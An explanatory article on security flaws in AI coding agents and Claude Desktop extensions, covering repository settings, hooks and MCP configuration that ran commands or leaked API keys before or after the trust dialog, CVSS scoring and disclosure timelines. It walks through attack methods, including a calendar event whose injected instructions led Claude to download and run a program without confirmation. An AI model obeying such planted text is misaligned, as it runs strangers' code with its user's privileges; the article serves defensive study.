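# Security flaws in AI coding assistants and agent extensions that trust untrusted input

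## What a coding agent reads and what it is allowed to do

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit them and run commands to complete programming tasks. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code also includes agents. A developer types a request in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes the code and runs the tests. Older assistants suggested a line of code for the developer to accept. A coding agent runs commands itself, usually on the developer's machine and with the developer's privileges, and much of what it reads comes from people the developer has never met. Since 2025, security researchers have reported a series of flaws in these products and their extensions. Typically, an outsider leaves text or settings where the agent will find them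 and uses them to run commands on the user's computer.

### Model, harness and loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that supplies tools, checks permissions and carries out actions. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. The harness gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. When the model outputs a tool call, which is a request for one of these tools in the agreed format, the harness checks the request against its rules, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model receives next.

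*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents Ark, a research prototype whose whole agent loop takes 18 lines of code. Before each query, the program assembles a context from the system prompt (the standing instructions), the task description and stored memory. It queries the model for the next tool request, executes the tool and returns the output, until the model requests "finish" or the loop reaches its maximum number of rounds. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a request to fix failing tests, which takes six steps from the first test run to the last, with each result informing the next decision. The loop puts whatever a tool returns into the context without sorting it by author, and that context determines the next action.

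Commercial products add several parts to this core. An MCP server is a program that offers the agent tools or data through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. Some servers run remotely and communicate over the network, while the harness starts local ones as processes on the developer's machine. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or just after an edit. Developers use hooks for chores like reformatting code because hooks run every time, whatever the model produces.

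Settings files configure all of this, and a file's location determines whom it affects and which value takes precedence. Anthropic ranks the scopes for Claude Code, from highest priority to lowest, as settings managed by an administrator, command-line options, the developer's private settings for one project, the project's shared settings, and the developer's general settings. The shared file is part of the repository, so everyone who clones it gets the same permissions, hooks and plugins. Strangers may have written that file, yet it overrides the developer's general settings, except for a few keys that Claude Code will not accept from a repository.

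The user can control what the agent does at two points. A trust dialog appears when someone first starts the agent in a folder, and the answer applies to the whole folder. An approval prompt appears before a single action, such as an edit or a command. The permission mode affects how many approval prompts appear. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before making edits and running most shell commands, but it runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode is the default for terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions from version 2.1.283 onward, so a developer who installs Claude Code today and keeps the default settings will see few approval prompts.

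### One ordinary task

Suppose a developer clones the repository of an open-source library, which copies the files and their history to her machine. She then starts a coding agent in the folder and asks it to set up the project and get the tests to pass.

| Step | What comes in | Who could have written it | What the step can touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone the repository | Source code, documentation, instruction files, settings | Anyone with commit access; anyone whose contribution a maintainer merged | The disk; normally nothing runs yet |
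| Start the agent | Project settings, hooks, MCP configuration, recent commit messages | The same people | Programs that the harness starts with the user's privileges, most of them only after the trust dialog |
| Load project instructions | CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, descriptions of skills | The same people | The model's context |
| Explore the project | README, code comments, lists of dependencies | The same people, and the authors of any code they copied in | The model's context |
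| Install dependencies | Packages and their installation scripts | Package authors, or whoever has taken over their accounts | Whatever the user's account can reach, unless a sandbox limits it |
| Run the tests | Test code, error messages, logs | Contributors and package authors | The same |
| Look up an error | Web pages, issue threads, pull-request comments, results from MCP servers | Anyone who can publish a page or open an account | The model's context and the network |
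| Edit and commit | The model's own changes | The model, working from everything above | Project files, and the shared repository if the agent pushes the changes |

The developer wrote only one sentence of this. Nearly everything else is untrusted input, meaning any text, file or setting that someone other than the user or the vendor could have written. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) point out in *Caught in the Hook* that any contributor with commit access can change the settings file, and that reviewers tend to treat such files as metadata and check them less closely than code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists messages from other agents as another source. Claude Code also saves notes for itself as it works and loads the start of them in later sessions, so a stranger's sentence that gets into the notes can outlast the session in which the agent read it.

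The access listed in the last column extends beyond the project folder. Anthropic says the agent can run any command that the developer could run. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the working folder, but Anthropic states that this boundary is a permission prompt and that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. Local MCP servers have the same access. Adversa AI, a security vendor, describes them as ordinary processes that run with the user's full privileges and are neither sandboxed nor confined to the project directory. On a typical developer's machine, that access includes login keys, cloud credentials and the source code of unrelated projects.

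The apparent limits on a coding agent differ a good deal in strength. The *Handbook* classes an instruction in a project file as a preference, a permission rule as a control and a sandbox as an operating-system boundary. If a developer writes in CLAUDE.md that the agent must never open the credentials file, the instruction reaches the model, but the harness does not enforce it. The harness does enforce a rule that denies access to the file. However, Anthropic cautions that a deny rule for a command matches the command as written, and recommends the sandbox where enforcement should not depend on the wording.

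### Why the model cannot simply ignore strangers

Prompt injection is text placed in material a model reads, which the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Vendors try to prevent this by telling the model which parts of its input are instructions and which are only data, but the way a model receives its input makes this difficult.

The harness joins the system prompt, the user's request, the files and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers label each part of the sequence by its supposed origin, and training teaches the model to give some labels more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, so they influence the model without enforcing any separation. *ASIDE* (2025) traces part of the problem to the first layer of the network, where an ordinary model converts a word into the same vector of numbers, its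 embedding, whether the word belongs to an instruction or to data. The paper proposes rotating the embeddings of data so that every data token is marked as data. Models with this change scored better than ordinary ones at separating instructions from data, even without dedicated safety training. However, the rotation only gives the model a cue to learn from and does not guarantee that the model will use it correctly on every input.

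An earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), tested nine models that were then state of the art and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message did not separate them either, and neither prompt engineering nor fine-tuning produced a model that did so reliably and stayed highly useful. Those models are long out of date, so the result is little guide to how often a current one fails, but the structural problem is less dated. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types fragments of database commands into a website's form field and the database executes them. Parameterized queries prevent this by passing the command and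 the value separately, so the database engine can never interpret the value as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent separation, because it only ever predicts the next token from the text so far. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and he proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider with fewer privileges gets to act on their behalf. He advises restricting what the model can do, since no one can guarantee that it won't be misled.

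His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. That system should never treat anything in a CV as an instruction. Coding agents are a harder case because some of the files they read contain instructions the developer wants followed. A developer who asks an agent to set up a project wants it to carry out the instructions in the README. CLAUDE.md exists only to give the agent instructions, and Claude Code delivers it to the model as a user message, next to what the developer typed. Even an agent that could perfectly separate instructions from data would therefore still have to decide whose instructions to follow, and how far.

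### Flaws in the harness and flaws that work through the model

Some of the reported attacks do not involve the model. The harness starts a program or changes a network address because of a file in the repository, before the model produces any output. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) demonstrated this in Codex and Claude Code. Once the user had trusted the folder, project files caused each harness to run a program from the repository before the user typed anything, with no response from the model and no approval of a shell command. In one of the cases that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported, which has since been fixed, the command ran before the user could read the trust dialog. Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, which describes other ways to bypass the same dialog, observes that attention has gone to prompt injection while old mistakes, such as trusting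 configuration files, still apply.

In prompt injection, the harness may work as designed. The model reads a comment, web page or calendar entry and produces a tool call that serves whoever wrote that text. The harness executes the call because its rules allow it.

If an attack would still work with the model disconnected, the flaw is in the harness. Such a flaw gives the same result every time, and a patch can remove it, but a more capable model doesn't help. Prompt injection results vary with the model, the wording and the run. A more resistant model helps, but no patch fully fixes the problem. An approval prompt appears after the model requests an action and before the action runs, so it doesn't stop a program that the harness starts without such a request. Attackers can also combine the two routes, for instance by getting the model to write a settings file that the harness will apply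 the next time it starts.

### How to read a vulnerability report

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parties trusted to different degrees, so a check is needed there. The task above crosses one when the harness adopts the repository's settings, another when it adds a web page to the context, and another when it treats the model's output as a command.

A threat model is a vendor's statement of which attackers and situations its product is meant to withstand. It often determines whether a finding counts as a flaw. For example, a program may start just after the user accepts the trust dialog. If accepting means the user is willing to run the author's code, the product has behaved correctly, and Datadog Security Labs accordingly advises developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. Adversa AI calls the same outcome a full compromise of the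 machine after one click on a generic dialog. The two largely agree on what the software does but disagree about what the user meant by accepting.

Most of the serious reports are claims of remote code execution, in which an outsider runs a program of their choice on someone else's machine. "Remote" refers to the attacker's location, but the attacker doesn't need to connect to the victim's computer, because the victim fetches the hostile repository.

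Publicly reported flaws usually receive a CVE, a shared identifier for the defect, and a short record. Miggo's *CVE-2025-59536* reproduces a typical record. It lists the defect (a bug in Claude Code's startup trust dialog), the effect (code in a project could run before the user accepted the dialog), the precondition (the user has to start Claude Code in an untrusted directory) and the remedy (an update).

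Beside the identifier there is often a CVSS score, from 0 to 10, for severity. Version 3.1 of the scoring system has eight base metrics:

- **Attack vector:** whether the attacker works over a network, from an adjacent network, locally or with physical access.
- **Attack complexity:** low, or high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control.
- **Privileges required:** what access the attacker needs beforehand.
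- **User interaction:** whether some other person has to do something.
- **Scope:** whether the damage crosses into components under a different security authority.
- **Confidentiality, integrity and availability:** how much the attacker can read, alter or disable, each rated none, low or high.

Each rating has a numerical weight. When scope is unchanged and there is some impact, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal and capped at 10:

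exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The same bug can receive different CVSS scores depending on how an analyst rates it. Suppose a repository takes over a machine when someone opens it, with low complexity, no privileges needed, user interaction required and all three impacts high. Under version 3.1, it scores 7.8 if the analyst rates the attack vector as local because the victim opens files on their own disk. It scores 8.8 if the analyst rates the vector as network because the files came from the internet. If the analyst also decides that opening a folder hardly counts as interaction, the network score rises to 9.8, and a change of scope raises it to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores from 9.0 are critical, so these judgments can change the severity label. Version 4.0 divides user interaction into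 passive and active and replaces scope with separate ratings for other affected systems, and its scores do not exactly match those of 3.1. Akto, another vendor, gives CVE-2025-59536 a score of 8.7, which is hard to interpret without the version and the individual ratings. Base scores also do not estimate how likely an attack is.

### What editors and browsers had to learn

Opening a stranger's files was risky before coding agents existed. Visual Studio Code, for example, lets a project define tasks that run scripts, and anyone who clones the repository receives those definitions. Until version 1.57, which Microsoft released in 2021, the editor had no general safeguard against a hostile project. It now opens unfamiliar folders in Restricted Mode. According to Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*, this mode disables or limits tasks, debugging, the terminal, many extensions and some project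 settings. The user can still read and edit the code.

That compromise suits an editor, because displaying a file to a person is mostly harmless. An agent, however, is exposed as soon as it reads a file. *Workspace Trust* acknowledges that any file an agent pulls into its context could in theory carry a prompt injection, so Restricted Mode turns agents off. Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders* describes a less restrictive approach, in which the agent still runs in an untrusted folder but connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands and asks for approval before using any tool.

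Browsers, by contrast, run a page's scripts inside limits, whether or not the user trusts the page's author. The rule that keeps one site's scripts away from another site's data dates from the mid-1990s, and browser makers were still adding defenses against injected scripts in the 2010s. Defenses against SQL injection, a server-side attack, also took years to develop. David C dates the attack's discovery to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, and says a decade of break-ins led to the safer defaults that have made it rare. He fears the same pattern for prompt injection, as companies build language models into most of their software first and learn from break-ins afterward.

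In February 2026 Check Point, the security company where Donenfeld and Vanunu work, concluded from their findings in Claude Code that "security controls must evolve to match the new trust boundaries." TechRadar's *Security experts flag multiple issues in Claude Code* put the sentence in its headline, and Vanunu told IT Brief UK that trust boundaries change once automation can influence execution. Check Point argues that configuration files used to be passive, that AI tools have made them part of the execution layer, and that merely opening a project is now a risk. The claim deserves scrutiny because Check Point sells security products, but that isn't grounds for dismissing it.

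Part of Check Point's claim already looks doubtful. Years before coding agents existed, Visual Studio Code project configuration could run programs through tasks, and Microsoft responded by blocking such configuration until the user trusts the folder. If the flaws in the harness repeat that mistake, the same control may be enough for them. Text that steers a model is more likely to be a new problem, since editors never had to guard against the text of a README. Whether Check Point is right depends on how many of the reported attacks exploit harness flaws and how many use steering text, and on how many of them existing controls would have stopped had vendors applied them properly.

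## Project settings that run commands

Claude Code keeps a project's shared settings in the repository so that a team can set up its code formatter or database server just once. Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* recommends the shared file for permission rules, hooks, plugins and the environment variables (named values that programs read when they start) that a project needs.

Donenfeld and Vanunu describe three ways a hostile version of this file could reach a developer. An attacker could slip it into a pull request alongside real code changes, publish a useful-looking project as bait, or take over one employee's account and add it to a company's internal repositories.

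### Which setting prevails

The settings scopes, ranked here from highest priority to lowest, differ in who can write them.

| Scope | Location | Whom it affects | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | A file or policy that an administrator deploys | Everyone in the organization | The administrator |
| Command line | Options typed at startup | One session | The developer |
| Project local | A private settings file in the project folder | The developer, in that project | The developer, or a stranger if the repository already contains such a file |
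| Shared project | The settings file committed to the repository | Everyone who clones the repository | Anyone with commit access |
| User | A settings file in the home directory | The developer, in every project | The developer |

Anthropic illustrates the ranking with the tips that Claude Code displays while it works. A developer who has turned them off for all her projects will still see them in a project whose shared file turns them on. Once she notices, she can turn them off again in her project-local file. The same ranking applies to settings that affect security and to environment variables in a settings file. These variables normally overwrite values the developer has set in her own terminal.

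Permission rules work differently, because Claude Code merges the lists from all scopes. A repository can add to the list of actions that need no approval, but a deny rule from any scope still takes precedence.

### Hooks that ran after the trust dialog

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested hooks first. They wrote a shared settings file with a hook that ran when Claude Code started and opened the Calculator, a harmless stand-in for any other program.

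When the researchers started Claude Code in the folder, the trust dialog appeared. GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025), a copy of Anthropic's advisory, quotes its question as "Do you trust the files in this folder?" The dialog also warned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". The researchers expected another prompt before anything ran, as with shell commands during a session. When they accepted, the Calculator opened immediately without a second prompt, and the session looked normal. With a different command in the hook, they gained remote control of the machine.

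Anthropic treated this as a fault in the dialog's wording. In version 1.0.87, it added a warning that accepting the dialog lets Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Project hooks still ran after acceptance, so the fix protected only users who read the warning and acted on it. In *TrustFall* (2026), a report for Adversa AI, Utevsky found that version 2.1 replaced the dialog with a more general one.

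### MCP servers that started before the user could answer

Before the second test, Anthropic had improved the dialog to warn that commands in the project's MCP configuration might run. Donenfeld and Vanunu thought this would make it much harder to persuade a user to accept, so they looked for a way to start a server without the user's consent.

Two Claude Code settings let users approve a project's MCP servers in advance. One approves every server the project defines, and the other approves servers by name. Both spare teammates from answering a prompt for each shared tool, and Anthropic's 2025 security guide described the list of allowed servers as part of the settings that engineers check into source control. However, Claude Code accepted these approvals from the same repository that defined the servers, so a stranger could write both a command and the approval to run it.

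When the researchers started Claude Code with such a file in place, Calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it, so refusing would have been too late to stop the command. As with the hook, they then used the flaw to take control of the machine.

This flaw is CVE-2025-59536. Its entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (NVD, 2025), lists Claude Code 1.0.111 as the first fixed version. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code no longer starts an MCP server before the user approves, whatever the repository's settings contain. Utevsky adds that Claude Code still accepts the two approval settings from the project once the user has trusted the folder.

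### A changed address that leaked the user's key

Donenfeld and Vanunu made the third finding while trying to monitor Claude Code's traffic. A settings file can define ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, the environment variable that determines which server receives Claude Code's requests to the model. The researchers set it to a proxy on their own machine, which recorded each request.

The proxy recorded several requests before the trust dialog was answered. They contained recent commit messages and file names from the repository, and each included the user's API key in plain text. An API key is a secret string that identifies a paying account to Anthropic's servers, and anyone who has it can use the account. If a repository's settings sent these requests to an attacker's server, the attacker would receive the key as soon as the victim started Claude Code in the folder. This is a credential leak rather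 than remote code execution, because the attacker doesn't need to run any code on the victim's machine.

The flaw is tracked as CVE-2026-21852, and NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix. Sources disagree about what Anthropic changed. Donenfeld and Vanunu report that Claude Code now postpones all network operations until the user accepts the dialog, while Utevsky reports in a table of patches that Anthropic blocked the setting from project files altogether.

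Anthropic's settings reference fits the first account better. It states that most environment variables from a project take effect after the user trusts the folder, and it names many variables that a repository can never set. The API address isn't among them, though the list may be incomplete. If repositories can still set the address, a user who trusts a hostile project's folder would send the key to the attacker.

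### Why one key could expose a team's files

An attacker with a stolen key can run queries at the victim's expense. Donenfeld and Vanunu found a more serious use in Workspaces, a feature of Anthropic's developer console that groups keys and files by team or project. Uploaded files belong to the workspace, not to the key used to upload them, so any key in the workspace gives access to files stored by colleagues who have never opened the hostile repository.

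Anthropic's file service lets users download files that its code execution tool created, but not files that people uploaded. To get around this restriction, the researchers uploaded a test file, confirmed that they could not download it, and asked Claude to copy it with the code execution tool. The service treated the copy as the tool's output and allowed the download, and the contents matched the original. They regard the restriction as an architectural choice and not a security boundary, since a developer who uploads a file normally has the original, but that reasoning fails when someone else has the developer's key.

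They conclude that the thief gets full read and write access to the workspace's files. The thief could delete files, add false ones, fill the 100 GB storage quota or use up the account's credits. The harm depends on what the team stores there, since a workspace with no files exposes little beyond the credits.

### What the scores of 8.7 and 5.3 measure

NVD lists CVSS 4.0 scores of 8.7 for the MCP flaw and 5.3 for the key leak. GitHub assigned both scores. The 8.7 that Akto quotes without further detail is therefore the version 4.0 score. GitLab lists the MCP flaw at 8.8 under version 3.1.

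In their version 4.0 scores, both flaws are rated as exploitable over a network, with low complexity, no privileges and only passive involvement by the user. The scores differ in their damage ratings, which are high for confidentiality, integrity and availability in the MCP flaw and low for all three in the key leak.

Version 4.0 rates damage to other systems separately, and damage to the workspace files belongs there because the files sit on Anthropic's servers, not the developer's machine. MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), the full public record of the key leak, rates that damage as none. The 5.3 score therefore leaves out what Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated with the key.

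Other ratings of the same flaw differ widely. The aggregator page *CVE-2026-21852* (vuln.today, 2026) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5, which it attributes to GitHub's advisory. That score is based on high damage to confidentiality, none to integrity or availability, and no user interaction. If an analyst also counted the ability to alter and delete workspace files as high damage to integrity and availability, the formula would give 9.8.

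A score of 9.8 would exaggerate the risk to a developer whose workspace is empty. It would also rank the leak above the MCP flaw, which makes little sense because an attacker who can run programs with the developer's privileges can usually read her stored credentials. The MCP flaw could therefore expose the same workspace files and anything else she can access. GitHub's scores rank the two flaws correctly, but rating the leak "medium", at 5.3, understates the risk to a team that keeps confidential files in a shared workspace.

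The MITRE record also contains an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, dated the day of publication. CISA listed no known exploitation but judged that the attack could be automated.

### From first report to disclosure

Check Point reported the findings to Anthropic one at a time and published them together on February 25, 2026, seven months after the first report. The table combines Check Point's dates with the versions in the advisories.

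| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Advisory published | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks run after a vague dialog | July 21, 2025 | August 26, 2025 | August 29, 2025 | 1.0.87 |
| MCP servers start before the answer | September 3, 2025 | September 22, 2025 | October 3, 2025 | 1.0.111 |
| API key sent before the answer | October 28, 2025 | December 28, 2025 | January 21, 2026 | 2.0.65 |

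Two of these dates conflict with other sources. GitLab dates the first advisory September 3, five days later than Check Point does. The last fix, in version 2.0.65, is dated December 28, but Sonar reports that Anthropic had patched another group of flaws in version 2.0.71 by December 16, and version 2.0.65 should have come out before that. December 28 may be the day Anthropic confirmed the fix rather than the day it released it. Either way, anyone running version 2.0.65 or later has all three fixes.

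### More ways around the dialog

While Anthropic was handling Check Point's reports, others found more project files that took effect too early. In November 2025, Anthropic published another advisory, which GCVE's *Claude Code vulnerable to command execution prior to startup trust dialog* (2025) lists as CVE-2025-65099.

The flaws Sonar found came from two sources. The first was Git, the version-control program used to track changes. At startup, Claude Code ran a Git command to check the state of the project. A project's Git configuration can name a helper program to run during that check, and an attacker could put any program there. Version 2.0.34 stopped running that command before the dialog, but Sonar found that version 2.0.50 still ran several other Git commands before it. One of them could start a program of the attacker's choice if the configuration set Git to verify signatures. An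 ordinary clone does not copy this configuration file, so the attacker would have to supply the whole project folder, for instance as an archive.

The other flaws came from Claude Code's own settings, which a user gets by cloning the repository. One project setting names a script that fetches an API key, and Claude Code ran that script before it displayed the dialog. A hook could also run before the dialog. Donenfeld and Vanunu's hook attack in July had required the user to accept the dialog first, so this second hook flaw was worse. Anthropic fixed both groups of flaws by version 2.0.71.

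Sonar points out that Visual Studio Code and JetBrains' editors had the same Git problem in 2021. In both, a harmless-looking status check ran a command from a project the user had not yet agreed to trust.

CVE-2026-33068 let a repository's settings file suppress Claude Code's trust dialog. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), Claude Code read that file to determine its permission mode before deciding whether to show the dialog. If the file selected bypassPermissions, a mode that runs everything without asking, Claude Code skipped the dialog on first opening and gave no notice. The user then worked in that mode without ever having agreed to trust the folder. The advisory classes the weakness as reliance on untrusted input in a security decision. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.53.

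GitLab lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8, while OSV's *GHSA-mmgp-wc2j-qcv7* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7.

CVE-2026-40068 followed a month later and didn't depend on a setting to get past the dialog. Git lets a developer keep several working folders for one repository, and a small file in each extra folder records where the shared data is. Claude Code used this file to decide whether the user had already trusted the project. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, versions 2.1.63 through 2.1.83 did not check the file's contents. An attacker could point it to a path the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would then skip the dialog and run the hostile project's hooks immediately. The attack is harder because the attacker has to name a path the victim trusted. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) dates the advisory April 24, 2026 and gives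 a score of 7.7.

### One fault patched piece by piece, or two faults

Between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic published at least five CVEs for flaws that let something in a project folder take effect before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Utevsky argues that such flaws occur because Claude Code accepts dangerous settings from project files. He writes that Anthropic has never addressed this cause as a whole, and that each patch deals only with the setting in the latest report.

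As evidence, he cites three flaws patched within six months, CVE-2025-59536, CVE-2026-21852 and CVE-2026-33068. He also cites TrustFall, his own finding, in which MCP servers start without further notice after the user accepts the dialog. Instead of more patches, he proposes a general rule that Claude Code should either reject any project-file setting that could let an attacker run more on the user's machine or show a separate warning before applying it.

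The number of advisories supports Utevsky's complaint, but his account of the patches is partly wrong. He lists both the API address and the bypass mode as settings that Anthropic blocked from project files. The evidence suggests that Anthropic did not block the API address. According to Anthropic's settings reference, project files could still select the bypass mode until version 2.1.257, long after the fix in version 2.1.53. Utevsky himself writes elsewhere in the report that Claude Code accepted the setting from a project but displayed a red warning first.

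Blake Crosley, a developer who compared the March and April advisories, gives a more convincing diagnosis. He finds that version 2.1.53 reordered the steps so that Claude Code decides whether to trust a folder before reading its settings. The fixes for the MCP servers and the API key similarly delayed an action until the user had answered. Crosley's general rule is to "interpret no workspace byte until the workspace path is explicitly trusted."

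The two rules would have stopped different flaws.

| Flaw | Would reading nothing before trust have stopped it? | Would refusing dangerous project settings have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hooks after a vague dialog (July 2025) | No | Yes, if the rule covered hooks |
| MCP servers before the answer | Yes | Yes |
| API key before the answer | Yes | Yes |
| Git configuration (Sonar) | Yes | No, it is not a Claude Code setting |
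| Key script and hooks before the dialog (Sonar) | Yes | Yes, if the rule covered both |
| Bypass mode | Yes | Yes |
| Forged Git worktree file | Yes | In part: the dialog would still vanish, but the hooks would not run |
| TrustFall | No | Yes |

Most of the flaws come from steps happening in the wrong order, and Crosley's rule covers all of those, including the two that used Git's files. It doesn't protect a user who accepts the dialog without knowing what will start. Utevsky's rule does, but because it bars every project setting that can run a command, it would also bar shared hooks, which are among the main reasons to commit the file. He understates this drawback when he writes that his changes would not break team workflows.

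Anthropic rejects Utevsky's complaint about what happens after a user accepts the trust dialog. In the reply he reproduces, its security team says the dialog is the security boundary for all project configuration, so a user who accepts it has consented to everything in that configuration. The team says CVE-2025-59536 counted as a flaw because the code ran before the dialog.

Anthropic's Claude Code doesn't fully follow this principle. Its settings reference lists variables that "a checked-out repository shouldn't control", and Claude Code ignores them in project files even after the user has trusted the folder. The list has grown over several releases. Version 2.1.251 barred repositories from choosing where Claude Code writes its own files, version 2.1.282 from choosing where it sends usage data, and version 2.1.290 from changing the timer on unanswered dialogs.

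Claude Code's defaults help explain this, because its treatment of a project's environment variables reverses once the user trusts the folder. Before then, Claude Code holds back most of the variables, including any new ones, and applies only those that Anthropic has classed as safe. It also immediately applies rules that deny an action or require a prompt, since they can only restrict the agent. After the user trusts the folder, a project's variable applies unless Anthropic has excluded it, which requires someone to notice that the variable is dangerous.

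Utevsky's charge of piecemeal patching is therefore strongest for what happens after the user accepts. Anthropic has a general rule for what happens before acceptance, but broke it repeatedly. Sonar's second Git flaw is the clearest case of a narrow patch to that earlier stage, because Anthropic had removed one command that ran before acceptance but left others of the same kind.

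## Desktop extensions and the calendar event

People connect Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application for macOS and Windows, to their files, email and calendars. An attacker's text can reach Claude through these services even when a conversation involves no repository, and so no project settings to tamper with. In February 2026, the browser security company LayerX reported that a single calendar event could lead Claude Desktop to download and run a program on the user's computer.

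### What an extension contains and what it can reach

At first, users installing a local MCP server needed developer tools such as Node.js or Python, had to edit a configuration file by hand and often got stuck on conflicting software packages. Anthropic's *Desktop Extensions* describes a format that reduces the work to downloading a file, double-clicking it and clicking "Install".

A desktop extension is a ZIP archive that holds a server's code, the libraries the server needs and a manifest. The manifest lists the extension's name, its tools and the settings the user must supply, and it specifies how to start the server. The files used to end in .dxt and now end in .mcpb. Model Context Protocol (2025), the project behind the open standard, has taken over the format from Anthropic.

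Users can install an extension from a directory inside the application or from a file that someone sends them. When they install from a file, Claude Desktop opens a screen where they review the extension's details and permissions, fill in its settings and grant the permissions, according to Anthropic's *Build a desktop extension with MCPB*.

Installing a desktop extension looks much like adding an extension to a browser. But Chrome runs its extensions inside a sandbox, without direct access to the operating system, while a desktop extension, like any local MCP server, runs unsandboxed with the access of the user's account. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* calls this "full system privileges", which is slightly overstated because the account may not have administrator rights. *Promptjacking*, a report from another security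 company, Koi, describes the same lack of isolation. Visual Studio Code extensions don't run in a sandbox either.

An extension's manifest can include a setting in which the user names the folders that the extension may use. Claude Desktop passes this setting to the server, but the server's own code has to enforce it. The other safeguards that Anthropic lists don't limit what an extension can do once it is running. Claude Desktop keeps API keys in the operating system's secure storage, updates extensions automatically and lets users see what they have installed. Administrators can block an extension or a publisher, or switch off the directory.

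### From a calendar entry to a running program

LayerX's demonstration used two connectors, Anthropic's term for links between Claude and outside tools or services. One was Google Calendar. The other was Desktop Commander, an extension people install so that Claude can control the computer's terminal and run commands. Its page in Anthropic's directory, *Desktop Commander*, lists 24 tools, including ones for reading files, writing files and starting processes.

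The attack has four steps.

1. An outsider puts an event in the victim's calendar. LayerX gave its event an ordinary title and two plain instructions, to copy code from a public repository onto the computer and to run the build file that came with it. A build file normally compiles a program, but its author can put any command in it.
2. The user asks Claude to check her latest calendar events and "take care of it".
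3. Claude calls the calendar connector, which returns the event's text. The text enters the model's context next to the user's request.
4. Claude treats the instructions as the task and calls Desktop Commander to carry them out. The outsider's program then runs with the user's privileges.

LayerX reports that no confirmation prompt appeared. It doesn't explain how the event would get into the calendar, but TechRadar's *Claude desktop extension can be hijacked to send out malware* describes the likely route, in which the attacker invites the victim to a meeting.

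LayerX says the attack works reliably, but it does not report the number of attempts, the model, or the permission settings on the test machine. It also says that small changes in wording can alter the model's behavior, and that it looked for the most generic event that would still work. The demonstration therefore shows that the attack was possible in February 2026, but it is poor evidence of how often the attack would succeed, especially with a later model.

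LayerX argues that a human assistant would have taken the request to mean resolving scheduling conflicts. That seems right for most calendars, but less obviously right for an event that reads like a list of chores. The user had told Claude to act on whatever it found in the calendar, so, as with a README, it couldn't ignore every instruction. Claude had to judge who had written the event and whether the user would expect it to run downloaded code, and it could also have asked her.

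### A harmless reader joined to a powerful tool

Both connectors worked as intended. The calendar connector returned the text of an event, and Desktop Commander ran the command it received. Claude selected tools to complete a request, which is its purpose in this application. The danger is that outsiders' text can pass from a tool that reads it to a tool that executes commands, with no check on whether that text should be able to trigger commands.

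Koi's findings show how this differs from an ordinary bug. In 2025 Koi examined Anthropic's own extensions for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which together had more than 350,000 downloads. The Chrome extension inserted web addresses into a script without escaping them, that is, without neutralizing the characters that could end the address and begin a command. If Claude read a hostile web page while answering a question, the page could supply such an address, and the tool for opening web pages would run the attacker's commands. Anthropic confirmed the flaws as high severity (CVSS 8.9) and finished fixing them on August 28, eight weeks after Koi's report, by escaping the text before the script runs.

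Desktop Commander runs commands by design, so an attacker doesn't need such a bug to run them. Neither connector's code has an omission that a patch could fix.

A user can also easily assemble the combination by accident. According to Anthropic's help page for extensions, an extension automatically becomes available in the user's conversations after installation. Someone who installs Desktop Commander to sort a folder therefore still has it when she asks about her calendar a week later. She approved each tool for its own purpose, and the installation screen for one extension doesn't describe what it could do together with another.

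Geordie's *Technical Advisory* (2026), an assessment by another vendor, points out that manually configured MCP servers carry the same risk. In its view, extensions make a known problem easier to run into, because one-click installation lets people collect powerful tools without reviewing them, and a directory listing may suggest more vetting than took place.

Udo Schneider of the security company Trend Micro has a rule for spotting such combinations. According to The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth*, he recommends that an agent have no more than two of four capabilities at once: communicating externally, accessing sensitive data, processing untrusted content and storing information long term. The calendar brings in untrusted content. Desktop Commander can provide the other three because it runs on the user's machine, where it can read files, save new ones and contact a server.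 Two connectors are enough to exceed Schneider's limit, and inspecting the calendar connector alone would not reveal the problem.

### Anthropic's answer and LayerX's reply

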